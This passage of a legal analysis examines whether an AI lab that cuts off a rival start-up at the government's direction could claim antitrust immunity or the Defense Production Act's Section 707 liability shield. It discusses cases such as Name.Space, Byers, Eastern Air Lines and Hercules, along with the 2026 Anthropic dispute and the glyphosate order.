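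A private company is clearly such a person, but some courts have protected companies from antitrust claims over specific acts that a federal agency directed. *Name.Space* is the most useful example for the directed lab. Network Solutions, a private company, ran part of the internet's address system under an agreement with the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. It controlled the root zone file, the master list that computers use to find addresses with endings such as ".com". Name.Space was selling addresses with about 530 new endings, such as ".formayor", but most internet users could not reach them because the endings were not on the list. In March 1997, Name.Space asked Network Solutions to add the endings.

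Network Solutions first consulted the body that coordinated internet addresses, which replied that it had no authority over the company. It then asked the National Science Foundation for permission to accept new domain name endings. The agency refused and told the company not to add any. In 1998 the government amended the agreement to require Network Solutions to request written direction from the Commerce Department before changing the list of endings. Name.Space argued that the company was abusing its control of an essential facility.

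The trial judge gave Network Solutions the immunity of a federal agency for everything it did under the agreement. The Second Circuit thought this was too broad because it might protect future anticompetitive conduct. It granted immunity only for the refusal to add new domain-name endings, because the agreement left "only one course of conduct open". The refusal also followed the government's published policy and cost Network Solutions the fees it might have charged applicants. A lab that removes a competitor at the government's request would find it harder to show that it acted against its own financial interest.

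The ruling is weaker support than it first appears. The amendment required Network Solutions to ask for direction before accepting or rejecting a change, so the court had to rely on the surrounding policy to conclude that the company had no choice. More importantly, Name.Space had agreed not to dispute the amendment's validity or the agencies' statutory authority, so the court did not have to decide whether the government could lawfully order the refusal. A rival of the directed lab would probably dispute that first.

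Other courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends. In a separate suit against Network Solutions, the D.C. Circuit (1999) said it was unsettled whether a contractor could claim such immunity at all. It worried that a contractor might be able to perform its contract in several ways, "only one of which is anticompetitive".

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, was more generous in *Byers v. Intuit, Inc* (2010). In 1998 Congress had told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to work with private companies to increase electronic tax filing. The IRS made an agreement with a group of competing tax software companies, which offered free filing to some taxpayers. A 2005 version of the agreement limited the free service to the 70 percent of taxpayers with the lowest incomes and barred any single company from offering it to more than half of all taxpayers.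 The IRS added these limits because it feared that too much free filing would drive companies out of business.

Taxpayers sued, claiming that the companies had raised prices by agreeing to restrict free filing. The trial judge thought the limits restricted competition in violation of the Sherman Act, but held that the companies were immune. The Third Circuit agreed that they were immune, requiring that the agency be acting under a clearly defined policy or program and that the company be acting at the agency's direction or with its consent.

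The taxpayers also tried to rely on *Otter Tail*, citing an inspector general's report that criticized the 2005 agreement. According to Accounting Today's *Court Rules in Favor of IRS and Free File Alliance*, this didn't persuade the appeals court because the taxpayers had left out the IRS's reply, which better reflected the agency's official position.

*Byers* is the closest of these cases to a joint denial, because the defendants were competitors acting together. But the IRS limited how much they could give away and didn't ask them to shut out a named competitor. And if "consent" covers informal approval, the test in *Byers* is hard to reconcile with *Socony-Vacuum*. The more cautious reading is that the agency must be carrying out a program that Congress authorized, as the IRS was. Fairness is a good argument for immunity in that situation, because Congress could hardly have meant a company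 to pay triple damages for following an agency's lawful directions. The argument is much weaker if Congress never gave the agency the power to issue those directions.

Courts call this protection an immunity, but neither *Name.Space* nor *Byers* decided whether a company wrongly denied immunity can appeal immediately. The software companies won before the exchange of evidence, which would have kept their legal costs down.

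### A request to three companies

Two senior White House officials invite the directed lab, a chip maker and a cloud provider to a meeting. The officials say that a start-up in Texas is training a system they consider dangerous, and ask the three companies to stop supplying the start-up. The executives agree before they leave the building. The start-up can't finish training its system and sues all three companies for jointly refusing to supply it.

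Under *Socony-Vacuum*, the officials' approval does not protect the companies, however senior the officials are. The oil companies' defense failed in that case because they lacked the approval that Congress required, so even a request from the President would protect companies only if a statute authorized it.

A contract argument also fails, because no contract required the denial. The lab may already sell models to the Defense Department, but that agreement does not concern the start-up. The Second Circuit has made clear that being a government contractor does not immunize everything a company does.

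Implied repeal is not much more promising. The SEC had supervised the sale of new shares for decades, but no federal agency supervises sales of computing capacity within the United States nearly as closely. The officials at the meeting were not exercising any regulatory power. The companies also faced no conflicting legal duties, since they could have complied with the Sherman Act by declining the request.

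The lab's best chance of immunity is to argue that it acted for the government, but this will probably fail too. Under *Name.Space*, the companies would have to explain why they had no other choice, and they could have refused a request. Under *Byers*, they might be able to rely on the officials' consent, but only as part of a clearly defined program, and a single meeting is not one. Neither decision binds the federal courts in Texas.

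The lab could instead deny that it agreed with the other companies. This is difficult after a joint meeting, but would be easier if an official had telephoned each company separately and each had decided for itself, without knowing or caring what the others would do. The start-up might then have to prove monopolization by one of them.

The companies would be much safer asking the government to act than acting at its request. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors can jointly lobby for a law that harms a rival, even if that harm is their motive. In *Noerr*, railroads had campaigned for laws against truckers. The three companies could therefore jointly urge Congress to ban sales to the start-up. But they could not safely stop supplying it while Congress decided, because their own boycott, not a law, would then cause the start-up's loss. WilmerHale describes a case in which lawyers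 for poor defendants refused new work until the government raised their fees. Their wish to influence the government did not make the boycott lawful.

### How stronger direction changes the result

If the officials knew about the denial and tolerated it, the companies would have even less to rely on than they had after the meeting. A contract could help them considerably, depending on its wording. A clause that required only "reasonable steps" toward safety would help as little as the one-sentence California law, because the companies would still be the ones deciding whether to cut off the start-up.

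A clause might forbid each company to supply the start-up until the Defense Department consents in writing. If the department wrote this clause as part of a program that Congress had authorized, the lab could make a serious argument under *Name.Space* and *Byers*. The start-up would look for emails showing that the lab had asked for the clause, because such a request would make the case more like *Otter Tail*. It would also argue that authority to buy computing services does not include authority to decide who else may buy them. That argument seems strong unless the statute behind the program covers more than purchasing.

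The lab would also have to keep track of when the contract expires. On the reasoning in *Socony-Vacuum*, the contract would be no defense for what the companies did after that date, even if it protected everything they did before. Suppose the contract expires on June 30, but the companies continue the denial until the end of the year. If the start-up loses $4 million a month, its losses after the contract expires are $24 million, or $72 million after tripling.

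A statute forbidding anyone to supply the start-up would solve most of these problems, because Congress can make exceptions to the antitrust laws. The companies would still need to stay within the statute's terms. If it banned only the sale of chips, it would not cover an agreement to withhold models.

A binding order from an official could protect the companies nearly as well, if a statute gave the official the power to issue it. The companies would then face a real conflict between the order and the Sherman Act, and could argue that they had no choice. If the official lacked that power, the companies would be relying on little more than a request. The Defense Production Act is the most likely source of that power, so the lab would need to know whether the act lets the government order a company to stop supplying a competitor.

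## What the Defense Production Act lets the government order from an AI company

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the Korean War, protects a company from liability for the results of complying with a rule, regulation or order issued under the act. An AI lab acting at the government's direction therefore needs an order to get this protection. No court has decided whether the government can use the act to order one company to act against another.

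Title I contains the power to give companies orders. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, explains that Title III lets the government finance production through loans, purchases and subsidies, and that Title VII contains definitions and various smaller powers. In an executive order since rescinded, President Biden used Title VII to require AI developers to report on their training, safety tests and model weights, but a duty to report would not give the lab a reason to cut anyone off.

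### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Title I (50 U.S.C. 4511) gives the President three powers, which he has largely delegated to federal agencies. Under the first, priority, an agency puts a rating on a contract, and the company must then perform it ahead of unrated work. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, according to a government audit cited by the law firm Haynes Boone in *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

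The second power, compelled acceptance, lets the President require anyone he finds capable of performing a defense contract to accept it. The third, allocation, lets him decide how companies distribute their materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. He need only consider the order "necessary or appropriate" for national defense.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes priority as well established and the other two powers as largely untested. The government used them to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. He cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, who found that the government has barely used allocation since Korea. Baker thinks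 its broad wording is the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

Suppose the lab rents out 50,000 AI chips, all of them booked, including 12,000 to the start-up in Texas. The Defense Department could place a rated order for the use of 10,000 chips, and the lab would have to displace other customers to fill it. If the lab didn't want the government's business, compelled acceptance could force it to take the contract. With an allocation order, an agency could decide how the lab divides all 50,000 chips among different uses.

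### Findings the President must make, and orders a company may refuse

The act lets the President use these powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

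The statute's wording supports the reading that these findings are required only to control a whole market, though the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. The narrower reading also fits practice better, since the government places 350,000 rated orders a year and no President could plausibly make the findings for each one.

AI chips might well count as scarce and critical. The second finding would be harder to make against a rival start-up, because it concerns whether the armed forces can get enough chips. If officials want to stop the start-up because its next system is dangerous, their reason isn't a shortage of chips for defense.

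A company can also refuse some rated orders. Under the Commerce Department's regulations (15 C.F.R. 700.13), and unless the department directs otherwise, it may do so when:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform;
- it produces the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years;
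- the buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.

A person who willfully disobeys a Title I order without such a ground faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives will care about the prison term.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to use these powers against Anthropic, an AI developer whose contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that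 Friday.

Rozenshtein distinguished two demands that Hegseth might have been making. The milder one was for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power expressly lets the President set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of its service, so the government was demanding a product the company did not sell to anyone.

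Some agencies have taken the view that the act can force a company to supply a new product, but this is disputed. Baker replied that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". A company's right to refuse orders for items it doesn't supply partly supports him. Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation power arguably favored the government.

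The more extreme demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but Anthropic might also object that retraining would violate the First Amendment by compelling the company to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein compared this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused the government's request because it sought authority "that Congress chose not to confer". But the FBI had relied on a general statute about court orders, while the DPA expressly allows some compulsion.

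Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest and immediately ask a court to block it. The deadline passed without an order. President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. These actions were hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, which was based on the assumption that the armed forces could not do without Claude.

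The episode is only partly useful to the directed lab because it concerned what a company must provide to the government, not what it must deny to someone else. An order to cut off a customer would avoid the main objection to the second demand, since the lab wouldn't have to make anything new. But it would raise the question of whether "allocating" a service includes withholding it from a named company.

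### An order to stop supplying a rival

A priority order could hurt the start-up without naming it. If the Defense Department orders the use of 10,000 chips, the lab might take all of them from the start-up and none from other customers. The order would be routine and almost certainly valid, but it would require the lab only to free 10,000 chips. The lab would choose which customers to take them from. The order also would not require the lab to cut off the start-up's remaining 2,000 chips.

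Allocation is the best basis for an order that names the start-up. The statute lets the President set the conditions on which companies distribute services, and one condition could be that a particular customer receives none. The Commerce Department's regulations also support such an order, because they provide for a kind of allocation order, called a directive, that can require a company to refrain from an action or can prohibit the use of selected materials, services or facilities. Any rationing also leaves somebody with less, and a manufacturer that lost its copper in 1951 was likewise cut off by government order.

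The main argument against such an order is that allocation is meant to divide a scarce supply among competing uses. The same regulations state a policy of using allocation only when priority orders can't meet defense needs or would severely disrupt the economy. They also state that allocation should not make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. The second policy protects suppliers, so it would help the lab more than the start-up, but under both, allocation is a way to manage shortages. An order to withhold chips from one company while other chips sat unused would not serve that purpose.

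The start-up would also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could fairly answer that the DPA is openly a statute for directing the economy. But he argues that an order becomes harder to defend the further it strays from priority access to existing products. A power to decide which AI developers may stay in business goes far beyond such access.

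A court would probably give great weight to what happens to the start-up's 12,000 chips. If an agency found a real shortage and moved them to defense work, the order would look like ordinary rationing, and the start-up would have a weak case. If the chips went to the lab's own commercial training runs, the order would look like a way to remove a competitor. An order issued only because the start-up's system is dangerous falls between these cases. The phrase "promote the national defense" is broad enough to cover it, but the word "allocate" may not be.

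For a joint denial, the government could send separate allocation orders to the lab, the chip maker and the cloud providers. Each order would face the same objections. Together, the orders would be easier to challenge on the ground that the government was controlling general distribution and needed the President's two findings. That challenge would be stronger if the orders covered most of the chips available to developers.

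### An order to take over a rival's computing capacity

If the start-up owned a data center, the government could place a rated order with it directly and have it run defense work ahead of its customers' work. Allocation might reach further, because the act's definition of facilities includes buildings and services related to their use. If the start-up used the center only for its own training, it could cite the own-use ground to refuse a rated order, but not to refuse an allocation order.

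These orders would bind only the start-up. But if the directed lab held a rated defense contract, it could place a rated order for computing capacity with the start-up, because companies generally have to pass a rating on to their suppliers. The lab could then use a competitor's data center for government work. The start-up could refuse on the ground that the lab already rents out computing capacity itself, and the order would then go ahead only if the Commerce Department overrode the refusal.

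The government can demand work from a data center under Title I, but it probably can't use the act to hand the building over to a competing lab. The original 1950 act had a separate title that let the government requisition property, on conditions and with compensation. That title would have been largely unnecessary if the power to "allocate facilities" already included the power to seize them. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the statutes allowing such takings, and the Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Congress let the requisition title expire in 1953.

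### An order to disable a rival's system

Breaking into the start-up's servers has the weakest basis of the three, because it neither puts one contract ahead of another nor distributes any material, service or facility.

The government's best argument would be that disabling a system is a service. The government could offer the lab a contract for it and use Title I to make the lab accept. A lab with a security team might sell something similar, such as testing a customer's defenses by trying to break in. But those customers consent, so the lab could refuse the contract because it does not sell intrusions without the target's consent.

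Even if the lab were willing, an order under Title I would not obviously give it permission to enter the start-up's computers. Title I governs a company's obligations to the government and its other customers, and it does not give the company rights over a stranger's property. A mill with a rated order for steel must deliver it, but can't take ore from a neighbor's yard to do so. The major questions doctrine would make it harder to read such permission into Title I, since nothing there suggests that Congress was thinking of sabotage.

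Officials who wanted the system switched off would do better to order the start-up not to use its own data center for the training run. Most of the objections to a supply cut-off would also apply to that order, but it at least concerns the use of a facility. It would also require no action from the start-up, which would therefore have nothing to be sued for.

### An expiry date of December 11

Most of the act is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed the temporary provisions for short periods. They lapsed on September 30, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress then revived them for four months and later extended them to September 30, 2026, in the annual defense authorization act. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law moved the expiry to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed that law by 370 votes to 48, and the President signed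 it on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

Title I was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but close to expiring. On November 30, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had not yet passed another funding measure and that senators expected another stopgap. That stopgap could renew the DPA again, as the September one did.

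Whether an order binds the lab could depend on when it was issued. Haynes Boone explains that during a lapse, companies continue to perform existing rated contracts, agencies can't issue new ones, and Section 707 stays in force. If the act lapsed on December 11, a rated contract signed on December 10 would still bind the lab, while one signed on December 14 would have no basis in Title I. It is less clear whether an allocation order issued before the lapse would still bind the lab, because the clause that preserves old obligations refers to contracts, guarantees, commitments and any "other obligation entered into" under the act. The start-up could argue that an order to cut off a customer is not an obligation anyone "entered into".

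### What H.R. 7688 would change

A longer renewal is pending in the House. Representative Warren Davidson introduced H.R. 7688 on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. It would extend the act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. In June Davidson also proposed adding the extension to the House's annual defense bill, through an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), published by the House Rules Committee.

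The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would narrow Title I in three ways. It would delete the words "or appropriate", so an order would have to be necessary for national defense. It would let the President use the powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. And it would limit control of a material's general distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

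These limits would protect the start-up less than they seem to. The President declares national emergencies himself, so he could declare one about dangerous AI and then issue the order. The time limit may not apply to an order against a single company, which arguably doesn't control general distribution. Deleting "or appropriate" would probably help most, because the government would then have to explain why no measure milder than cutting off the start-up would work.

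The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000 and let agencies waive their own regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. If those technologies include advanced AI, an agency might waive the rules that now let a company refuse an order.

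## The liability shield for obeying a Defense Production Act order: Section 707

A company that obeys a DPA order may have to break promises to its other customers. Section 707 protects it from liability for doing so, even if a court later finds the order unlawful. The protection is therefore most valuable when the order's legal basis is weakest, as it would be for an order to cut off a named rival. Lawyers agree that Section 707 covers breach of contract but disagree about whether it covers torts. The provision next to it appears to rule out federal antitrust claims.

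Section 707 would remain in force if Title I lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists it among four provisions exempt from the act's sunset clause, so a lab that followed an order before the lapse could still rely on it if later sued over what it did under that order.

### The words of the statute

Section 707 appears at 50 U.S.C. § 4557. It begins "No person shall be held liable for damages or penalties" and covers any act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Defense Production Act.

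The phrase "held liable" refers to the outcome of a lawsuit, and the text does not bar anyone from suing. Section 707 is therefore probably a defense to liability rather than an immunity from suit, so the lab could not count on an early appeal.

"Damages or penalties" clearly covers fines and compensation for victims. It doesn't obviously cover injunctions, so a rival could still ask a court to make the lab resume supply, although the court would first have to deal with the government's order. A customer that had paid in advance might also get its money back, because a refund for an undelivered service is arguably not damages.

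The word "compliance" limits the protection to what the order required, but "directly or indirectly" extends it along the supply chain. The original text referred to a person's own compliance until Congress removed the word "his" in 1952. The Justice Department said in a Supreme Court brief that the Senate committee wanted to protect a company that could not deliver because its suppliers had to obey an order. If the government made a chip maker divert chips promised to the lab, the lab could rely on Section 707 against claims by its own customers.

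The order must also be issued "pursuant to" the act. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the clause that protects a company even if a court "thereafter" declares the order invalid, because that clause would protect almost nobody if every unlawful order fell outside the act. The better reading is probably that an official with DPA powers must have genuinely tried to use them, even if he misjudged their limits. On this reading, an order to move the start-up's chips to defense work would qualify despite the doubts about its validity, but an order to break into the start-up's servers might not, since it resembles nothing in the act.

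The word "thereafter" also limits how long the protection lasts. Once a court has struck down the order, the lab can't keep refusing to supply the start-up and claim to be complying with it.

### Late aircraft and informal demands

*Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), written by Judge Ainsworth for the Fifth Circuit, is the most detailed appellate opinion on Section 707. Eastern had ordered nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft for about half a billion dollars. Ninety arrived an average of 80 days late, and Eastern won a judgment of about $24.5 million. The manufacturer, by then McDonnell Douglas, blamed the delays on the Vietnam War.

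Airliners and military aircraft had the same priority rating at the time. The Defense Department wanted its orders filled first and asked that airliners lose their rating. After the industry objected, the department withdrew the request, and in return the manufacturers informally gave particular military orders preference. The federal official in charge of priorities approved this arrangement in a July 1966 letter that circulated throughout the industry. Officials also told companies that if they resisted an informal request, a formal directive would follow. The president of Menasco, which made landing gear for Douglas, testified that serving Douglas first would have been in his company's economic interest, but that he believed he had no choice.

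The trial judge told the jury to excuse only delays caused by formal orders. The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial, holding that informal demands could be "orders" under Section 707. The DPA doesn't define "order," and courts had interpreted similar laws from the First World War to cover a polite request that a manufacturer was in no position to refuse. Congress had also wanted companies to cooperate promptly, without waiting to be compelled. The court thought it would be unreasonable to protect a company that obeyed an invalid formal order but not one that gave in to a demand the government could have enforced.

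*Eastern Air Lines*, a Fifth Circuit decision that binds federal courts in Texas, could help the three companies that agreed at a White House meeting to stop supplying the start-up. They could argue that the officials' request was an informal DPA order. But in *Eastern*, the demands on the aircraft industry carried out a publicly known policy, and the officials behind it could have issued a formal directive the next day. The White House advisers never mentioned the DPA and may not have had any power under it, and it is doubtful that anyone could have formally ordered the cut-off. The companies would have a much better case if they had asked for a written order that cited its legal authority.

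The ruling did not settle the manufacturer's liability either, because Section 707 excused only the delays that the government's policy had caused. Eastern blamed many of the delays on poor management at Douglas, so a second jury would have had to decide which ones the policy had caused.

### The meatpacking order and the suits against Tyson

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 outbreaks closed several large American meatpacking plants. On April 28, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Secretary of Agriculture DPA powers over the meat supply and directed him to take appropriate action to keep processors operating in line with federal health guidance. The Secretary did not issue formal DPA orders to the plants.

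Workers and the families of deceased workers sued Tyson Foods in state courts, alleging that it kept plants open without protecting the people inside. Tyson tried to move the suits to federal court under the federal officer removal statute. A private company can use this statute if it was acting under a federal officer, has a plausible federal defense, and faces a suit connected with what it did for the officer. Section 707 could supply the defense, but Tyson still had to show that it acted under an officer.

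Tyson's argument that it had acted under federal direction failed in two federal appeals courts. *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021) concerned deaths at a plant in Waterloo, Iowa. The Eighth Circuit held that the government had not enlisted Tyson to do government work merely by treating food production as critical infrastructure and encouraging it to continue. The April order didn't help Tyson, because the workers had fallen ill before the President signed it. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), about infections at plants in Texas, the Fifth Circuit also found that officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not directed it to.

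Both rulings decided only whether the cases belonged in state or federal court, so they didn't settle what Section 707 covers. Still, *Glenn* came from the same court that had accepted informal demands in *Eastern Air Lines*, and plaintiffs will cite it whenever a company describes encouragement as an order. *Glenn* and *Eastern Air Lines* are compatible. The aircraft suppliers in *Eastern Air Lines* faced a credible threat of compulsion if they refused. The removal statute also requires more than pressure, since the company must have been helping an officer carry out federal duties.

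That requirement could be a problem for the lab. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not act under a federal officer just by obeying regulations, however detailed. A lab that runs defense work on 12,000 chips is plainly helping the government, but one that has only received an order not to supply a rival looks more like a regulated company. Unless it had another route to federal court, such as a dispute between citizens of different states, it might have to present its Section 707 defense to a state judge. (The rival would have to bring a federal antitrust claim in federal court anyway.)

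### Agent Orange and the bill for settling

From 1964 to 1968, chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under DPA contracts. Veterans later sued nine manufacturers, claiming that dioxin, a toxic byproduct, had damaged their health. The companies settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before trial. To decide whether the settlement was fair, Chief Judge Jack Weinstein of the federal trial court in Brooklyn then had to estimate how strong the companies' defenses were.

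As Judge Weinstein explained in *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* (1984), both sides accepted that Section 707 protected performance of the contracts but disagreed about which claims it barred. The companies argued that it barred every claim, in contract or tort, while the veterans argued that it barred only claims by customers whose orders the government had displaced. Alternatively, the veterans argued that it applied only if the priority rating itself, rather than performance of the contract, had caused the injury. Weinstein gave the example of a rating that forces a factory to start production before it is ready, so that an employee gets hurt.

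Weinstein doubted that Section 707 covered torts at all. If it did, he would have applied it only to strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defective product even if it was not careless. Such liability might result from obeying an order, whereas a negligent company is liable because of its own carelessness. His views carry some weight, but he was assessing a settlement and didn't have to make a final ruling on the defense.

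Two of the manufacturers then tried to recover their costs from the government. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), Hercules had contributed about $18.8 million to the settlement and the Wm. T. Thompson Company about $3.1 million, and together they had spent more than $9 million on their defense. The government had required Thompson to produce Agent Orange under threat of civil and criminal fines, and had partly taken over its processing facilities. Thompson argued that this compulsion and Section 707 together implied a promise by the government to repay it.

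The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in contract claims against the government, rejected the argument. It read Section 707 as protecting a company only against claims by customers whose orders a DPA contract had displaced. The Supreme Court also ruled against Thompson, six to two, but for a different reason. It explained that the statute "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity" (quoted in Greenspoon and Class, 2020, *Defending the Producers*). In a footnote, the Court expressly declined the government's request to limit Section 707 to claims by displaced customers.

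The Supreme Court therefore left the question about torts open. *Hercules* also makes it risky for the directed lab to settle early. If the lab pays the start-up $50 million to avoid a trial, it can't use Section 707 to recover the money from the government, even if the defense would probably have succeeded.

### Does Section 707 cover torts?

The argument that it does can be set out in five steps:

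1. Section 707 protects against "damages" for "any act" and does not mention contracts.
2. Its wartime predecessors covered only a default "under any contract or order", and Congress left those words out in 1950.
3. Courts normally assume that Congress changes the meaning of a law when it removes a limit.
4. A Senate report of 1952 described the protection as covering liability "under contract or otherwise".
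5. The government can prosecute a company for disobeying a DPA order, so the company should not have to pay others for obeying it.

The broad wording is the strongest part of this argument, particularly because courts now tend to give more weight to a statute's text than they did in 1984. Weinstein answered that Section 707 must be read together with Title I. Congress gave the protection in exchange for the duty to put government orders first, so the protection should match the risk that duty creates, which is usually that a company will have to break other contracts. Anyone who supplies the government runs the risk of supplying a dangerous product, with or without a DPA order, and the separate government contractor defense already addresses that risk.

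Opponents also question whether Congress meant anything by the change in wording. The Justice Department noted in its *Hercules* brief that the relevant 1950 committee reports do not explain it. Weinstein thought Congress would have been explicit about such a major change in tort law, as it was in 1958, when a committee report on indemnities for defense contractors discussed possible enormous claims. More recently, as Greenspoon and Class describe, the health secretary used a separate statute to protect makers of ventilators and other COVID-19 equipment from tort claims shortly before the President invoked the DPA. That step would have been less necessary if Section 707 already provided this protection.

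The Senate report is ambiguous. It includes the words "or otherwise", but according to the same report, doctrines such as impossibility, which belong mainly to contract law, already covered many of the same cases. As for fairness, a company deserves protection from the consequences of obeying an order, but an order to build ventilators doesn't require the company to assemble them carelessly.

Each side has overstated its support somewhat. Greenspoon and Class, who defend manufacturers in product liability suits, argue for the broad reading but acknowledge that no court had explicitly adopted it for torts. The Justice Department, which didn't want to reimburse the chemical companies, told the Supreme Court that every court that had considered the broad reading had rejected it. It cited *Eastern Air Lines*, but that case was only about contracts, and the court interpreted Section 707 generously.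 It also cited *United States v. Vertac Chemical Corp.* (1995), in which the Eighth Circuit refused to let Hercules use the section as a defense to liability under federal environmental law. *Vertac* is better support for the narrow reading because it shows that a court will not apply the section to every legal duty a company breaches while filling a DPA order.

The lab may not need to win this argument if it is sued over a supply cut-off. The Agent Orange suits were about a harmful product, whereas a start-up that loses its chips would be suing over the displacement itself. Even the Justice Department accepted in its brief that a displaced customer might sue for interference with its business, and it treated Section 707 as Congress's response to that risk. The lab therefore has a good chance of defeating a tort claim by a rival that was also its customer, even on the narrow reading. It would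 probably need the broad reading to defeat a claim by a rival that had never bought anything from it.

### The glyphosate order

The debate became relevant again on February 18, 2026, when President Trump used the DPA for glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weed killer Roundup, and for elemental phosphorus, which manufacturers need to make it. The White House's *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (2026) gave the Secretary of Agriculture power over priorities and allocation for both materials. It also states, unusually, that it "confers all immunity provided for in section 707 of the Act". The order notes that the two materials have only one domestic producer but doesn't name the company. *The Round-Up Executive Order* (Gremillion, 2026), a commentary for the Consumer Federation of America, identified the beneficiary as Bayer, which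 bought Roundup's maker, Monsanto, in 2018.

Many thousands of people have sued over Roundup's alleged links to cancer, so the sentence drew immediate attention. Legal Planet's *More Pesticides Please* (2026), a post on an environmental law blog, described the order as letting manufacturers continue without worrying about liability. Brett Hartl, an environmental campaigner quoted by Common Dreams, called it "clearly designed to offer a broad immunity".

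Others expected less protection from Section 707. Farm Policy News' *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production* (2026) relayed a report that the immunity covers producers that comply with federal directives. *Glyphosate Workers at Risk* (2026), a post on a workers' compensation blog, cited legal experts who said that Section 707 has historically not applied to product liability suits like those over Roundup. It added that a broad reading could also hurt employers and insurers, which often try to recover from the manufacturer what they have paid a sick worker. In late February, Drugwatch's *Will Trump's Glyphosate Order Shield Roundup* (2026) concluded that the reach of Section 707 would remain uncertain until a court applied it in this context.

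The narrower reading seems right, mainly because the President can't expand a statute by citing it in an order. The order confers the immunity "provided for in section 707", so a company still has to show that its liability resulted from compliance. Somebody who used Roundup for 20 years and developed cancer in 2024 was not injured by compliance with a 2026 order. Many plaintiffs also complain that the product carried no cancer warning, and the order doesn't forbid one.

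What a producer must do to comply is unclear. One sentence requires domestic producers to comply with "this order", but nearly all the order's instructions are for the Secretary. One requires him to ensure that his own orders don't endanger the "corporate viability" of a producer. That instruction limits the Secretary, not juries, though Bayer could argue that large verdicts would defeat its purpose. If the Secretary later ordered a company to produce a fixed quantity and somebody claimed that this batch had made them ill, the company would have a stronger Section 707 defense. The court would then have to decide the question about torts that *Hercules* left open.

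If officials offered an AI lab an immunity clause copied from the glyphosate order, the clause would likewise add little to Section 707. The lab would gain more from a precise instruction about which chips to withdraw, from whom and for how long.

### Why federal antitrust claims get through

Section 707 provides no defense to antitrust claims. Under Section 708(a), the next provision in the U.S. Code, no provision of the DPA gives anyone "any immunity from civil or criminal liability" under the antitrust laws or creates defenses to antitrust actions, with one exception for certain voluntary agreements. Read alone, Section 707 would seem to cover antitrust claims, because triple damages are damages, a refusal to supply is a "failure to act", and the section contains no exception for the Sherman Act.

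The lab could reply that Section 708 is about voluntary agreements, so Congress was thinking of companies that choose to cooperate, not companies under compulsion. It could add that Congress is unlikely to have meant to threaten executives with prison for disobeying an order and then make their company pay triple damages for obeying it. This is a reasonable complaint about the policy, but the words "no provision" make it hard to read such an exception into the statute. The result is also less harsh in practice, because a company that withholds supplies only on government orders will seldom have broken antitrust law.

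Section 708(a) also weakens the lab's argument that a binding order implicitly displaces the Sherman Act. Courts infer displacement when Congress has left the relationship between two laws unclear, but Congress has addressed it here. The lab would do better with arguments that don't rely on the DPA for immunity. It could claim to share the government's status for conduct the government compelled, as Network Solutions did in *Name.Space*. It could also deny any violation, since a start-up alleging monopolization must prove anticompetitive conduct by the lab, and the order is good evidence that the government made the decision.

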